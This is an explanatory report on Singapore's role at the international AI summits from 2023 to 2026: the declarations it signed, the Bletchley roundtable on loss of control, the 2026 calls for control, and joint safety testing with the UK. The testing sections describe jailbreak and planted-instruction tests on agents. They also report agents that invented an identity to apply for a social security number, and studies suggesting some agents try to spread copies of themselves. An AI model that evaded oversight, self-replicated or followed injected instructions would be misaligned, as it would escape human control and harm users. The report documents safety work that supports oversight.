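# Josephine Teo and Singapore's positions at the international AI summits, 2023–2025

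## What were the AI summits, and who spoke for Singapore?

At the international AI summits, governments, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and uses of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, and France hosted the third in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of digital affairs, represented Singapore at Bletchley and Paris. Janil Puthucheary, a more junior minister in her ministry, represented it in Seoul. The series has since moved to India, where Teo spoke in February 2026, as Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records.

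### From frontier safety to "action"

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit on 7 June 2023. The week before, dozens of AI experts had warned that the technology could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cites that warning, along with the speed of AI development, and argues that no country could deal with the risks alone. The announcement also promoted Britain as a place to do AI business, giving figures for the size of the British AI sector and noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices in London.

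The summit was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition in the UK's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the category changes as the technology advances. In November 2023 the standard example was OpenAI's GPT-4. The UK wanted to concentrate on two dangers from such models. One was misuse, for instance by someone seeking help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The UK thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were better left to other international forums and national policy.

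Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and civil society groups called the summit a missed opportunity, partly because it put speculative future risks ahead of harms already happening. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a similar complaint more diplomatically in London on the first day. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes her asking whether it is not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his healthcare plan. One of the summit's four sessions on risk did cover some of these concerns, dealing with elections, crime and inequality.

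About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Several governments and companies also agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. The UK launched the first AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, and the US announced its own the same week. Singapore was among the British institute's first partners, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

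None of this was legally binding. A political declaration sets out what governments believe and intend, and a government that ignores one may harm its diplomatic relations but breaks no legal obligation. A treaty legally binds the states that join it. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI at the time, and the UK and other nations welcomed that work at Bletchley. However, TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) reported that officials at the summit made no attempt to agree on enforceable rules.

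Six months later the hosts in Seoul widened the agenda to three priorities: safety, innovation and inclusivity. South Korea's science minister said the meeting had "added discussions about innovation and inclusivity" to the safety talks, in a report carried by Fox News (2024). The safety work continued. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that Seoul brought an interim version of the scientific report and safety frameworks from a broader set of companies. Leaders there also agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

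The break was sharper in Paris, where France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, a turn RUSI describes as unexpected. Teo recalled in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Preparing to Monitor the Impacts of Agents* (2026) that the preoccupation at the time was DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, and what its models revealed about China's capabilities. Singapore used the new name but still presented its contribution as work on safety. Its ministry titled its announcement from Paris *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025).

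### Who represented Singapore

Teo has sat in Singapore's parliament since 2006 for the governing People's Action Party. The Parliament of Singapore's *Mrs Josephine Teo* lists junior posts in finance, transport and foreign affairs from 2011, then three years as minister for manpower from May 2018. On 15 May 2021 she took over the Ministry of Communications and Information, which became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) on 8 July 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits. She therefore appears in the documents under two titles for the same job. When she went to Bletchley she was also minister in charge of Smart Nation (the government's digitalisation programme) and cybersecurity, and second minister for home affairs, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *Guest of Honour*.

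Teo attended the Bletchley summit in person, and Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong joined the second day by video at Sunak's invitation. Lee and Sunak had launched a strategic partnership in September 2023 in which their countries agreed to work on international standards for technologies including AI. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced before the summit, in *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that Lee would speak about Singapore's practical, risk-based approach to AI and about involving a diverse range of stakeholders in safety work.

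Lee gave his own account on Facebook afterwards, which the Singapore Economic Development Board (2023) reported. He wrote that the leaders had grappled with deep ethical questions and that AI systems "must be imbued with human context and human values". His examples were self-driving cars and doctors who rely on AI-generated diagnoses. He welcomed the UK's new institute and its cooperation with Singapore on safety testing, and mentioned AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary toolkit for testing AI systems. These are the concerns of a country that expects to use a lot of AI. The account doesn't mention losing control of frontier models, the subject of a session his minister had chaired the day before. A week later, Lee said that Singapore had to gain experience of operating AI, including its pitfalls, before it could regulate it well. Goh (2023) reported in *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must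 gain experience, understand pitfalls* that Lee conceded his government, like most, knew less about AI than the industry did.

Lawrence Wong became prime minister on 15 May 2024 and joined the online leaders' session of the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May. Puthucheary, senior minister of state in the communications and health ministries, represented Singapore in person at the summit and at the AI Global Forum held alongside it. In *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024), Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named only Wong and Puthucheary as participants, not Teo.

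Teo returned for the Paris summit. According to MDDI, she joined closed-door roundtables on 9 and 10 February 2025 and sat on two panels. She announced three initiatives on AI testing at the first panel, which was about collaboration between industry and government. The Tony Blair Institute organised the second on the sidelines of the summit. Her theme was the need to balance AI's potential with safeguards. Singapore endorsed the leaders' statement at the close of the summit.

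### The roundtable on loss of control

On the first day at Bletchley, Teo chaired the roundtable on loss of control over frontier AI. It was one of eight, four on kinds of risk and four on what companies, governments and scientists should do. Under the programme, which the UK had published in October as *AI Safety Summit* (2023), her group was to discuss whether and how very advanced AI could lead to a loss of human control and oversight, what risks this would pose, and what tools could monitor or prevent it. The British government's AI taskforce had also prepared ten-minute demonstrations for that day, including one on loss of human control, according to a progress report reproduced in *On the UK Summit*, a commentary on the event.

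The organisers kept the press out of the roundtables, but the chairs gave feedback by livestream at the end of the day. The UK also published a short summary of every session in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), with six bullet points on Teo's.

It begins by describing the AI systems of 2023 as relatively easy to control, because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and had limited ability to act in the real world. These limits were shortcomings of the models rather than built-in safeguards, and future models would probably improve on all of them, with significant consequences. No one could be sure that a system with high cognitive abilities would decide as a human would. Without adequate supervision, it might consider actions that its developers neither anticipated nor intended.

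According to the summary, current models posed no existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially evade human control. But there was too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". (A misaligned system is one whose aims differ from those its developers intended.) The claim about future AI is modest and comes with no probability or date.

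The roundtable's summary then suggests that it might be suitable to take more substantive action in the near term, such as greater restrictions on, or "potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development". People could keep benefiting from existing AI while researchers worked on safety. The summary thus presents the lack of evidence as a possible reason to act early rather than wait. The suggestion is heavily hedged, and the summary says such measures would work only if developers complied and governments could stop bad actors from getting around them. An open letter in March 2023 had called for a six-month pause on training large AI systems, and many in the industry had already dismissed it as unenforceable. The summary concedes the difficulty and mentions "new incentives and levers" without specifying any.

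Under the remaining proposals, which did not require a pause, society would decide what it should never leave to an AI system and how to avoid relying on AI too much. Developers and governments would test models rigorously in secure environments and study how a loss of control could happen.

Of the eight roundtable summaries, only Teo's includes the idea of a pause. The UK's summary of the whole summit also leaves it out of a list of "more ambitious policies" for later meetings, although that list includes a presumption that models are dangerous until proven safe. Others at Bletchley also raised the idea. Protesters outside the gate demanded a pause, and inside, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, told reporters that he opposed one for now but that the industry would have to consider it seriously within the next five years or so. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023),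 one private-sector delegate thought that systems with rogue behaviours, difficult for humans to control, could emerge between 2025 and 2030. The CSIS analysis repeats the more reassuring part of the discussion, that current systems were easily controlled and posed no existential risk, but omits the pause.

The chair's summary records what came up in the discussion and is not a statement of Singapore's policy. The UK went over the points with each chair, so Teo presumably accepted this one as a fair account of her session, but that does not mean she agreed with everything said there. The text attributes no point to any speaker, so it is unclear whether a minister, a company or a researcher suggested the pause. The UK added that it was publishing the summaries as chair of the summit and "not as a UK government policy document", so this one can hardly have committed Singapore.

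Singapore set out its formal position three weeks later, in a written reply to Louis Chua, a member of parliament who had asked what the government planned to do in AI governance after signing the Bletchley Declaration. *MCI's response to PQ on Government's Approach On Governing Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023), dated 22 November, cites international alignment, a mapping between AI Verify and an American risk framework, and partnerships with the UK and the US. It does not mention restricting or pausing frontier development.

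Teo's *Opening Remarks* (2023) to an AI conference in Singapore on 4 December 2023 are a better source for her own view of the risk than the roundtable. She said that AI agents acting autonomously might behave in ways "inimical to the interests of human societies", that there was no reason why this could not happen, and that AI might then present existential risks to the world. This is firmer than the summary from Bletchley, and she said it in her own name as minister. She called for international cooperation and sharper research questions, and again did not propose a pause.

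In February 2026 Teo said that when the summits began "AI agents were not a thing" and nobody was talking about them. That is about right for the products on sale in 2023, but she had talked about agents herself within five weeks of Bletchley. She said that agentic systems had since "taken off", and that their autonomy made them useful but also brought new risk. This removes much of the basis for the roundtable's reassurance, which rested on models that waited for prompts and could not carry out a plan. In May 2026, in her *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she listed loss of control among the security concerns that experts were raising, and referred to studies suggesting that some AI agents seek to spread copies of themselves at the expense of safety.

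## What did Singapore endorse, and what did the texts oblige it to do?

Singapore endorsed six joint texts at the first three summits and a seventh in New Delhi in February 2026. None of them is legally binding, so how much a government promised depends largely on the verbs. A government that "commits" to something invites others to hold it to account. One that "plans" or "intends" to act can more easily change course, and one that "recognises" or "notes" a point promises very little. On that reading, Singapore agreed to cooperate on research, build up its capacity to test AI systems and share results. The most demanding passages concern countries where companies develop frontier models, and Singapore has few such companies, if any.

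### Two texts from Bletchley

In the Bletchley Declaration, Singapore, 27 other countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The United States and China both endorsed that statement, which is probably the declaration's main achievement. The signatories were much vaguer about what they would do. They "resolve" to intensify their cooperation, to support a network of research on frontier AI safety, and to identify, understand and "as appropriate" act on the risks. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times in total.

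The governments also accepted that policies could differ with each country's circumstances and laws, and that they should consider the value of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. They placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the companies developing the models. Singapore could agree to all of this without changing anything at home. The only item with a date was the next meeting, in 2024, which took place in Seoul.

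On the summit's second day, a smaller group went further and met to agree on how to test the next generation of models. It brought together leaders from ten countries, including Singapore but not China, the EU, and executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the resulting statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognise an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models, both before and after release. An external evaluation is a test by someone other than the developer.

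The statement limits governments' role to seeing that models "developed within their countries" are tested. Read literally, this means that the United States should see that someone tests OpenAI's models, France should do the same for Mistral's, and Singapore has almost nothing to do.

Other passages do apply to a country that mainly imports its AI. Governments "will plan to" share the results of evaluations with countries where companies will deploy the model, if they can do so safely, securely and appropriately. Singapore would normally receive these results. Under the statement, governments in those countries also remain responsible for protecting their own citizens. An importing state therefore keeps much of the risk and depends on other governments, or on the developers, for the evidence. That is a good reason to learn to do the testing itself, and the statement includes a plan for governments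 to invest in public testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances".

Singapore designated an AI safety institute in 2024, which met the statement's call for a testing body. Anyone can verify that, but it is much harder to check whether the US or British government ever told Singapore what its tests had found. The statement requires no public record of such exchanges, and a government that wants to withhold a result can easily argue that sharing it would not be safe, secure or appropriate.

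### Seoul and the missing thresholds

The same ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration at the leaders' session on 21 May 2024. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it and the summit's other two texts. The declaration adds few duties. Leaders "support" efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, "strive to promote" cooperation on safety research, and "note" a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

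The annex, a Statement of Intent on safety science, is more specific about what governments might do together, but no firmer about whether they will do it. They "may", for example, share information about what models can do, exchange tests and data sets, and monitor harms and safety incidents. The governments also express a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. Although that wording is weak, they did set up the International Network, and Singapore takes part in it.

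The following day, 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The ministers were more cautious about testing than the leaders at Bletchley. They recognised a role in "promoting" credible external evaluations, rather than in seeing that evaluations happen, and only for models that could pose severe risks. As at Bletchley, this role covered only models developed in their own jurisdictions.

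However, the ministers also recognised a role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, including the risks from their deployment and use within the ministers' jurisdictions. Of all the passages in the summit texts, this one most clearly applies to Singapore, where many people use frontier models even if nobody builds them. It still doesn't require a law, since a voluntary framework would satisfy the wording as well as a licensing regime would.

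The ministers' most ambitious plan was to agree on thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without measures to reduce the risk. They said a model could cross such a threshold if it could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating without permission. With the second capability, the subject of Teo's roundtable at Bletchley entered a text that Singapore had formally endorsed.

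The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* made this ambition sound like a firmer commitment. It said that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, and quoted Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, as saying that they would collaborate to "set" them.

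The Paris summit ended in February 2025 without agreed thresholds. In September 2026 a group of national leaders, including Wong, still referred to "capability thresholds" as a matter for a future institution. Two months later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the newest declaration on frontier AI contained no shared risk limits. AI companies have written thresholds into their own safety frameworks, as they had promised in Seoul, but a company can revise its thresholds by itself.

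This undertaking was about the easiest to check of everything Singapore endorsed between 2023 and 2025, because it had a set subject and a deadline. It is also the clearest failure. Singapore shares the responsibility with 26 other countries and the EU, and it is unclear whether Singapore made any proposals of its own.

### Broader texts in Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI. Its signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, encourage innovation, avoid concentrated markets, and make AI sustainable. They listed safety and security among the qualities AI should have, along with openness, inclusiveness and transparency. They commended the work done at the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments launched there. Krishnamurthy (2025),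 in *AI Action Summit*, reported that the meeting had sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists Singapore, China, the EU and the African Union Commission among 64 signatories.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, and their objections had little in common. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The US government gave no comparable explanation, but JD Vance, the vice president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

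The result was slightly awkward for Singapore, which had signed its Memorandum of Cooperation on AI safety with the UK only three months before. But signing the summit text committed Singapore to very little, and nothing in the British objection suggested that the UK wanted less cooperation on testing. Singapore's signature therefore does not show that it chose the French agenda over the British one.

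A year later Singapore also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) lists it among the 88 countries and international organisations behind the text. This time the United States joined, as did China, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A revised draft circulated among EU governments, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), opens with a Sanskrit motto about welfare and happiness for all and ties AI's promise to sharing its benefits. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the final version contains no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

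| Text | Parties, including Singapore | Main undertaking | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Resolve" to cooperate and support safety research | Barely, apart from the next meeting, which took place |
| Bletchley safety testing statement, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU, with companies | "Plan" to invest in testing and share results | Investment, yes; sharing, mostly no |
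| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | "Support" safety institutes; "shared ambition" to build a network | Yes; the network exists |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "Plan" to identify thresholds for severe risk | Yes; no agreed thresholds followed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 64 signatories | Shared priorities on access, openness and sustainability | Barely |
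| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Voluntary initiatives | Only by following each initiative |

### Control and oversight in 2026

Singapore's language became stronger in the second half of 2026. In September 2025, the country had told the UN Security Council that people would use AI "whether we like it or not" and that the question was how to harness it for peace and security. That statement supported existing efforts, such as a process on responsible military AI and a roadmap from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

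On 21 September 2026 Wong was among the signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an initiative of Norway and Finland. The leaders cited recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The next day Wong posted that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight" (AsiaOne, *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control*, 2026).

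The call makes three requests. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

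"Mandatory" is a stronger word than any the summit texts use about testing. It is less clear who would impose the requirement. The request is addressed to companies, which could make testing mandatory under their own rules without a law. The wording could also mean a legal requirement, which is the more natural reading of a call for stronger oversight. But Wong didn't commit Singapore to legislate, and Singapore's own testing schemes had been voluntary.

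At Bletchley, governments planned to pass test results to countries where companies deployed a model, subject to several conditions. The 2026 call is for countries in all regions to have access to the expertise and the evaluations themselves. This matters to Singapore because such access would make a country that imports models less dependent on what a developer's home government chose to share.

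The Finnish presidency lists the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission, as signatories of the call. The call's weakness is that the list does not include the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. France is also absent, which Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put in its headline. Singapore thus joined a group of governments asking for tests of models that companies mostly build outside their countries.

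Five days later Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, took the idea of an institution to the UN General Assembly. He said countries should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a treaty that sets out general principles and creates bodies to continue the work, leaving much of the detail for later agreements. Unlike the summit texts, a convention on AI would be legally binding.

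Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) and CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) both present the UN framework in their headlines as a Singaporean proposal, but Balakrishnan put forward no draft and only asked states to explore the idea. Garekar also describes the September call as demanding binding international oversight, although its signatories only asked states to explore an institution. Both ideas are at an early stage, and Singapore has neither committed to nor ruled out either.

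Balakrishnan compared the institution he had in mind to two UN-linked bodies. The International Telecommunication Union manages global telecommunications and sets technical standards for them. The International Atomic Energy Agency also sets standards, but it is better known for inspecting nuclear facilities to check that states are keeping their promises. An AI body that only set standards would be much easier to create but much less able to stop anyone doing something dangerous. In the words Garekar quotes, Balakrishnan asked for common technical standards but did not say whether the body should have inspectors.

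He was firmer on slowing AI development, saying it was "too late to call for a halt" given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already had frontier models. He was judging feasibility and didn't argue that a halt would be undesirable, and he named loss of control first among the risks. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. The argument is reasonable, but the same rivalry and financial incentives would get in the way of an effective treaty. A convention that the United States and China ignored would have the same gap as the September call.

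A month later, Wong made a smaller and more practical proposal of his own. At a virtual meeting on 28 October with leaders from the European Commission and other countries, he suggested a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and see what went wrong in practice, before considering a wider framework.

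Wong's model was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He argued that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but that governments and businesses also encounter failures when they use the models. Many of these failures cause no harm and so trigger no existing duty to report, but reporting them could still warn others.

This position fits a country without frontier developers better than Singapore's other 2026 positions do, because a user of AI can contribute to it directly. It also follows up on the monitoring of safety incidents, which leaders in Seoul had listed as a possible step. A pilot could start with a handful of countries. Its value would depend on whether participants reported embarrassing failures, and Wong left open whether developers would have to take part.

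Incident reporting came up again on 9 November in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Singapore did not sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration was open to further endorsements, but Singapore does not appear to have joined since or explained why it stayed out.

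The content of the Paris Call offers no obvious reason. Its signatories recognised the value of common incident categories and faster information sharing, which is close to what Wong had proposed twelve days earlier. On testing, it is softer than the text he had signed in September, since developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Some other parts are more demanding, committing developers to having ways of shutting down models within their control and policymakers to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. Singapore may have had reservations about having to offer those channels, but this is a guess.

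Singapore's absence from the Dutch list in November was not unusual. Only five of the 20 countries on the Finnish list in September were on it, and the 15 missing included Australia, Germany and Spain as well as Singapore.

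## What came of the safety testing cooperation with the United Kingdom?

Singapore and the UK have taken part in and published three rounds of AI tests, all as members of the International Network. They do not appear to have published any test that their two institutes ran by themselves. The cooperation gave Singapore practice in running evaluations and a leading role in the Network. Most of the published findings concern how to test AI models rather than how safe any particular model is.

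### The agreements

The two governments' first written agreement on AI cooperation was a memorandum of understanding on emerging technologies, dated 27 June 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit. On AI, they committed only to exploring cooperation, according to MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024).

At Bletchley on 2 November 2023, IMDA agreed to work with the UK's new AI safety institute on tools for evaluating frontier models. In a statement the UK government published that day, Teo agreed that governments should be able to test how safe frontier systems are. She said the objective was a shared understanding of the risks. She did not say that Singapore would test any model before its release.

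Singapore had no AI safety institute (AISI) of its own until 22 May 2024, when, during the Seoul summit, it gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) records. IMDA still sets baseline policy, deals with foreign partners and shares the technical work. Singapore AISI's *About Us* mentions a grant of S$50 million, which began in October 2022, well before the designation. The grant covers the centre's work on "trust technologies" in general, including ways for businesses to share data, so it is not a budget specifically for testing frontier models.

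Teo and Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, signed the Memorandum of Cooperation in London on 6 November 2024. It has four areas:

- **Research:** joint work on developing safer AI systems and managing risk.
- **Global norms:** international safety standards and protocols, possibly through the International Network.
- **Information sharing:** more exchange of knowledge between the two institutes.
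- **Testing:** joint development of frameworks for testing AI systems throughout their lifecycle.

MDDI adds that the memorandum covers frameworks for information sharing and intellectual property rights. These matter a lot in practice because an institute may be unable to pass on a test set or a result if it is unclear who owns it. Neither government appears to have published the memorandum itself, and MDDI's announcement gives no budget, deadlines or planned tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether either government has fallen behind. Australia signed a similar memorandum with the UK in May 2026 and published a summary, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (Australian Government, 2026).

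Later in November 2024, Singapore also made an arrangement with the EU. According to BABL AI's *Singapore Strengthens Global AI Safety Collaboration with EU and UK Agreements*, it covers testing of general-purpose models, benchmarks and tools, and work on standards. The International Network held its first meeting that month. Because the three arrangements overlap, it is hard to credit any later result to one of them.

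### Three joint exercises

The first joint test was under way before the ministers signed the memorandum. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, to see whether they would get the same result from the same test.

The three countries' results did not match at first. On a set of primary-school maths problems, Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, while the UK got 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text they allowed it for reasoning. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2%. On a reading test, for which the three had deliberately written different prompts, scores ranged from 73.3% for the UK to 82.7% for the US, with Singapore at 77.5%. The International Network of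 AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy for current models, but the purpose was to try out the process.

This bears directly on the plan at Bletchley for governments to share test results. A country that receives a score from abroad needs to know how the testers got it, because a difference of six points may come from the software and not the model. The pilot is also the best published example of British and Singaporean staff working closely together, although it included the Americans too. Experts from the three institutes met every week.

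Teo announced the second exercise at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information called it a joint testing report with Japan. The report, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), names the UK as a third lead. Singapore and Japan led the half on languages, and the UK led the half on cybersecurity.

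For the language half, the testers started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Network members translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though not every language got the full set. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). Another AI model judged each response, and human annotators from the participating institutes checked its verdicts. When the verdicts differed, the testers used the human one.

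*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but did not identify which model received which score. Safeguards were mostly slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, with acceptability of only about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, however, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

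The results on the AI judge are probably more useful than the safety scores. The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often it missed responses that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, and the model explained what the sample would need and added some cautions. The AI judge accepted this as factual, but the human annotator rejected it for seeming to encourage the test. Evaluators rely on AI judges because people can't read every response, and errors like this make a model look safer than it is.

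Vij and colleagues acknowledge that they did only one run per language, with few annotators and only two models. Translation also caused problems. Canada's annotators assessed the Cantonese answers by the law and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer tested misuse.

In the cybersecurity half, the UK tested Mistral Large on two sets of hacking problems, one supplied by France, to see whether the model's skills depended on the language of the prompt. Singapore helped with the analysis. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes gave no scores for this half in its report and warned against treating either half as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release.

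The third exercise was about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The Network published it on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were explicit requests for something harmful. Others seemed harmless, but the agent had to read a file that contained a malicious instruction, or post tweets from a list that included a password.

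The two agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The best result for any combination of model and risk was 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the previous exercise. Seah and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. That is plausible, but a failure didn't always mean that the agent did harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

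A few agents also seemed to notice that the setting was artificial. One invented an identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the exercise as a simulation to be used responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English. It is unclear whether those agents would have behaved better or worse with real tools, which weakens the test.

The UK's strand tested two open models on hacking tasks to see which test settings mattered. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could produce per task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. Faults in the test machines turned up in 13–40% of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may understate what they could do. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that a low limit on text could hide the abilities of stronger models. Models have improved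 so much since 2025 that this caution now matters more than the original finding about the limit.

The British and Singaporean institutes mostly worked separately in this exercise. UK AISI credits six countries, not including the UK, with specific contributions to Singapore's strand. It also does not list Singapore among those that ran or analysed the hacking tests.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the roles of all ten Network members. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that Kenya, or the much richer Canada, ran a model in any exercise. Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator who can't run and repeat a test isn't fully independent. By that standard, Singapore did well out of the cooperation,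 since it now has the platform, staff and experience to test models itself.

None of the three reports describes a test of a frontier model before its release, which was the larger ambition of Bletchley. Anyone could download the three models that the institutes tested in the first two exercises. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

### New names and separate work

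The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The institute was set up to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. It now concentrates on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons, and leaves out bias. Singapore's institute kept "safety" in its name and has a broader remit, which includes testing how models behave across languages and cultures and studying emotional dependence on AI. The two bodies have less in common than they did in 2023, but the renaming can't have caused the division of labour, because the UK had already taken the cybersecurity half of the exercise released in Paris.

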